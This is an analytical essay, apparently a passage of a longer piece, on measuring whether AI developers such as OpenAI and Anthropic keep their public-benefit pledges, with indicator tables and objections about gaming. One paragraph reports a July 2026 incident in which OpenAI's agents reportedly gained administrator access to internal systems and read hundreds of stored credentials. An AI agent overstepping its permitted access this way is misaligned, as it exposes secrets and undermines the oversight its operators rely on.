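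The two appointments make the best indicators because each has a deadline and anyone can see whether it has happened. OpenAI appointed the director, Paul Christiano, but the nonprofit still had no chief executive in September 2026. Part of the request for transparency is just as clear, because the group asked for specific disclosures, including the terms of the Foundation's warrant and a September 2024 board document about the committee's powers.

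The other two are much harder to fail. A director who always votes for the company's interests can still claim to have taken the conflict seriously, and "significant resources" could mean two assistants or a staff of fifty.

Not For Private Gain partly fixed the second problem in September 2026, when it proposed eight topics for OpenAI's first annual report. It asked OpenAI to report the committee's resources in specific numbers that people could track over time. If OpenAI reported that the committee had twelve full-time staff one year and five the next, the decline would be obvious even without an agreed minimum.

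The other topics are what counts as a "safety and security" decision, how the committee has used its authority, how it learned of incidents, how directors handle conflicting duties, how OpenAI would carry out its promise to help a rival, whether a share sale would weaken the nonprofit's control, and how the board decides which directors are independent. The group also asked more pointed questions under these headings, such as whether the committee had reviewed the Pentagon contract and whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyers.

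These are good questions, but they are requests for information rather than tests. Even if OpenAI answered all eight honestly, the public would still need to decide which answers were unacceptable. Nearly all of them also belong to the procedural reading, so a reader of the completed report could know who approved each model but not whether the models had helped anybody. This focus is reasonable for a group concerned with the attorneys general's conditions, but it leaves the rest of the pledge unmeasured.

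*OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics of the company, graded OpenAI in October 2026 on what it described as OpenAI's duties under the law and its agreement with California. It credited OpenAI with meeting the minimum requirement on board control, which was a good test because OpenAI had to add one director by a certain date and could have failed. It also said that OpenAI had missed the requirement's "intent", but this had no threshold, so OpenAI could not have known how many directors would satisfy the graders.

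A company that does exactly what the text requires, seven weeks before the deadline, may be doing as little as it can. But if critics raise the standard whenever a company meets it, the company has less reason to meet the next one. The graders are independent of OpenAI but not neutral, because they wrote that it was "never realistic" to expect the company to put its mission ahead of profit. Graders who expect failure can still grade fairly, but they are easier to trust if they publish the pass mark before they start grading.

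### Anthropic's report and its fund

Anthropic has promised to "transparently chart our progress" towards its public benefit goals. It will publish a Public Benefit Report every year. The 2026 edition assesses each of the company's five pillars and ends with comments from the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei wrote that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith".

The pillars describe desired outcomes for the world. Under the fifth, AI delivers "transformative benefits that reach people everywhere", and "the opportunities AI creates are distributed". But as worded on Anthropic's website, none of the pillars includes a number or a date. The word "distributed" doesn't specify how widely, so any distribution of opportunities would fit it.

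The examples in Anthropic's foreword are more concrete, and most measure use or activity. The World Health Organization's Africa office now produces its report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a day. This saves time, but the outcome that matters is whether fewer people caught the disease. Security staff using Claude found more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. How much this protected people depends on how many of the flaws were fixed before attackers found them.

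In Burkina Faso, a team from the International Rescue Committee, an aid organization, used Claude to turn clinic registers into digital dashboards. The dashboards recorded over 6,000 women at prenatal visits, but only 1,762, fewer than 30% of that number, gave birth with a health worker present. The team is investigating the gap, which may be partly due to women who were still pregnant. The percentage could become a good indicator if Anthropic promised to help raise it to 50% by a certain date and then reported whether it had. So far, it shows a problem that AI has helped to find but has not solved.

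Anthropic asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. A survey of users can't show whether everyone shares the benefits, because it leaves out people without access and people who lost work to AI but never used it.

Anthropic's promise to fund public benefits is more specific. According to its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund will receive 5% of the company's shares if stockholders approve. The board may add 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline.

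That rule leaves the size of the fund's stake uncertain. Suppose the company's value triples. If each step is half of the original baseline, there are four steps, and the fund could hold up to 13% of the shares. If each step is 50% more than the one before, there are only two full steps, and the fund could hold up to 9%. The additions are at the board's discretion, so it could also stop at 5% without breaking its promise.

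The fund is also a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so moving shares into it doesn't yet give anyone else anything. Anthropic chose a company over a charity so it could give in different ways, such as paying people directly, and says it will not use the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. But Willison noted that a public benefit corporation doesn't have to file public documents with the tax authority every year, as a nonprofit does, and the fund may be just as hard for outsiders to track. A better indicator would be how much money had reached people outside Anthropic by the end of, say, 2028.

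### Scoring companies on their promises to the White House

The most systematic check of AI companies' promises covers commitments they made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that signed. The eight commitments were mostly about safety, security and public trust, and included testing models for dangerous abilities and labelling AI-generated content.

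The researchers divided the commitments into 30 indicators, keeping the original wording so that no company could object that it was being judged on something it hadn't pledged. A company got one point for an indicator if its public documents showed that it had met it, and zero otherwise. For example, the researchers split the commitment to research AI's risks to society into four questions, including whether the company takes steps to protect children.

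OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83.3%), and Apple scored lowest, with 13%. The average was 53%. The top six companies all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, and each scored at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without permission. The average score for protecting them was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

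Only one commitment was mainly about benefit. It asked companies to support AI research on problems such as climate change and cancer, to help students and workers prosper from AI, and to help citizens understand it. These are measures of activity, so with one point for each, a company that funded a few scholarships could score as well as one that retrained a million workers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such scoring leaves out valuable information, but chose it because it requires fewer subjective judgements.

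The more serious weakness is that the researchers used only what the companies published about themselves. They had a good reason to exclude leaks, news reports and outside analysis, which was to let every company control its own score. But this also rewards companies for publishing what they do. If one company does 24 of the 30 things and publishes evidence of half of them, it scores 12, while a company that does 15 and publishes evidence of them all scores 15. Weight security may look worse than it is because describing defences in detail may help a thief.

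Public documents can also make a developer look better than it is. A score based on them would credit assurances like OpenAI's claim of constant oversight, which the California Attorney General alleges was false. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to the company's internal systems and read hundreds of its stored credentials, according to Not For Private Gain. The study covered documents only up to the end of 2024, so the incident doesn't refute OpenAI's score, but it shows that a high disclosure score guarantees little.

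Wang and colleagues similarly recommend that a commitment specify its goal and the evidence that would show it had been met, suit the company making it, and be verifiable by the public. They suggest that companies report six months after signing, and that the reports should help to show whether the companies did anything they would not have done anyway.

The proposals compare as follows.

| Proposal | Reading it fits | Threshold and date | Who judges the result |
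|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware's statement to stockholders | Whichever the board prefers | Every two years; the board sets the standards | The board |
| OpenAI's annual report | Whichever OpenAI prefers | Every year; no required standard | OpenAI |
| Not For Private Gain's five indicators | Procedural | One year; clear for the appointments and named disclosures | The group and the public |
| Its eight topics | Mostly procedural | The first annual report; no pass marks | The group and the public |
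| *OpenAI Report Card* | Mostly procedural | California's deadlines; none for "intent" | Critics of OpenAI |
| Anthropic's five pillars | Parts of several | None in the pillars' wording | Anthropic, with comments from its trustees |
| Wang and colleagues' scores | Mostly procedural | Public evidence by the end of 2024 | Academics, using the companies' documents |

### Measuring outcomes directly

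Governments and economists already have ways of measuring whether people are better off, and developers could borrow them.

The Sustainable Development Goals, which the United Nations adopted in 2015, include a target of reducing deaths in childbirth worldwide to fewer than 70 per 100,000 births by 2030. The target has a threshold and a date, which the world could miss and probably will, and international agencies compile the figures. But the death rate reflects the combined work of everyone from midwives to road builders, so a developer that adopted the target would need to state its own part, such as how many clinics it would equip and how much it expected deaths there to fall.

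Economists can also estimate what a free product is worth to its users by asking how much money they would accept to give it up for a month. They pay some participants to actually give it up, so that people have a reason to answer honestly. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues have used this method to value search engines and social networks.

The method can separate one developer's contribution from everyone else's. Suppose a user would give up ChatGPT for $4 a month but would want $30 to give up all chatbots. OpenAI then adds only $4 a month to what she would have without it, because she could switch to a rival. The $30 measures the benefit she gets from all chatbots together, so a developer should not claim it as its own contribution.

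This method shouldn't be the only measure, for two reasons. Rich people ask for more money than poor people do to give up the same thing, so a banker's convenience would score higher than a farmer's harvest. The method also covers only users' own use. The translator who lost her work might give up chatbots for nothing, but she would want everyone else to give them up too, and the method doesn't measure that.

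### Five sample indicators

The indicators below are illustrations. No developer has accepted them, and reasonable people could choose other thresholds.

| Reading | Sample indicator | Who would check it |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto | By the end of 2028, an outside panel has ruled on at least 90% of the claims of harm it received before 2028, and the developer has paid every award in full | The panel, whose members the developer cannot dismiss |
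| Floor | In 2029, everyone in a random worldwide sample of 3,000 adults can get useful answers to 8 out of 10 everyday health and legal questions, free and in their own language | A survey organization |
| Distributive | In 2028, at least 25% of the computing power the developer uses to answer requests goes to users in the poorer countries that contain half the world's people | An auditor with access to the developer's records |
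| Side-constraint | From 2027, the developer does not supply any customer it knows, or has strong reason to believe, is using its models to track people for their political views, in any country | An auditor with a security clearance |
| Procedural | For every major model released in 2027, the body responsible for safety recorded its decision and reasons before the release | An outside law firm that reads the minutes |

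The Pareto indicator measures whether people made worse off by AI are compensated, because some people almost certainly will be worse off and testing for that alone would add no information. The indicator is hard to fake, since claimants who weren't paid would speak up. But it misses people who never realize they lost a job because of AI, and compensation can't make up for a death.

The floor indicator sets a much lower bar than OpenAI's own ambition to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI". A survey can show that the developer missed this floor by finding one person below it, but it can't show that everyone has reached it. If 1 person in 1,000 were below the floor, a random sample of 3,000 would still miss all of them about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So even if the survey found nobody below the floor, some 8 million people could still be there. The sample would also have to exclude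 places where the developer can't lawfully operate, unless the developer is responsible for the result regardless of what governments do.

The procedural indicator follows a suggestion in Not For Private Gain that the attorneys general require the committee to document important safety decisions when it makes them. Records made at the time are harder to fake than an explanation written after an accident. If Google had no body clearly responsible for these decisions, it would fail this indicator unless it created one or explained why its ordinary management should count.

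Outside assessors already evaluate OpenAI's safety work on its premises, and independent checks on benefit could follow the same model. An auditor of computing records could work under the assessors' rules, which OpenAI has extended to cover discussions with employees and cooling-off periods. So far, the arrangement covers safety but not who benefits.

### Objections to measuring

People change their behaviour when somebody measures it, and AI developers have plenty of staff who could work out how to pass a test of benefit without helping anyone. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control.

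The distributive indicator would be fairly easy to game. Suppose users in the poorer countries receive 20 of every 100 units of computing power. The developer could reach 25% by adding 6.7 units there, since 26.7 / 106.7 ≈ 0.25. Making its chatbot's answers longer would use the extra units, even if users didn't want longer answers. The developer could also reach 25% by cutting service to richer countries by 20 units, which wouldn't help anyone in the poorer ones.

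The best defense against gaming is to pair measures that are hard to game together. Besides measuring the share of computing power that goes to poorer countries, an auditor could ask a sample of users there whether they had finished what they were trying to do, and check that the total computing power they received had risen. The first check would catch long, useless answers, and the second would catch a share that rose only because of cuts elsewhere. For the floor indicator, the survey organization could keep its questions secret until the day of the test, as schools do with exams. Determined developers will sometimes cheat successfully anyway, but with no measure at all they could break the pledge without needing to cheat.

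A second worry is that measures narrow the mission to what people can count. A developer can more easily count answers to medical questions than tell whether people feel less free because AI can watch them, or whether children are learning to think for themselves. If managers' bonuses depend on the number of answers, they may neglect freedom and learning. A developer that publishes many favorable figures can also make anyone who raises an unmeasured harm look sentimental.

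This is a good reason not to treat indicators as a definition of the mission, but they can still help to detect a breach. Failing a well-chosen indicator is strong evidence that a developer broke the pledge, under the interpretation of the pledge that the indicator is based on. A developer that passes may still have broken the pledge in another way. A developer's report should therefore include written judgements about what the figures miss, preferably by people outside the company. The trustees' comments in Anthropic's report are a step in that direction, though the trustees are part of Anthropic's own governance.

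For some products, an AI developer can measure benefit by choosing at random who gets the product first. This partly answers the hardest objection, which is that nobody can isolate one company's effect on humanity because wages and health depend on thousands of things and AI companies copy one another. Suppose a developer offers a free AI system to 200 clinics and draws lots so that 100 get it this year and the others next year. If the share of births with a health worker present rises from 29% to 41% in the first group and from 29% to 33% in the second, the system probably accounts for about 8 points of the first group's 12-point rise. This requires a phased rollout, which is common anyway when a developer can't train everyone at once.

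Drawing lots works badly for measuring effects on jobs, because a translator in a town without the product still competes with people who have it. For these effects, the critics and the developers could divide the loss caused by the whole industry according to each company's market share. The translator in the earlier example earns $13,000 less than she would in a world without AI translation, so if OpenAI did 40% of all AI translation, its part would be $5,200. That is far more than the $1,000 she lost compared with a world without OpenAI, but the companies' parts would add up to her whole loss. The rule is crude, because a careful developer with a large market share would be assigned more of the loss than a reckless one with a small share. The side-constraint and procedural indicators don't need this rule, since they measure only what the developer itself did.
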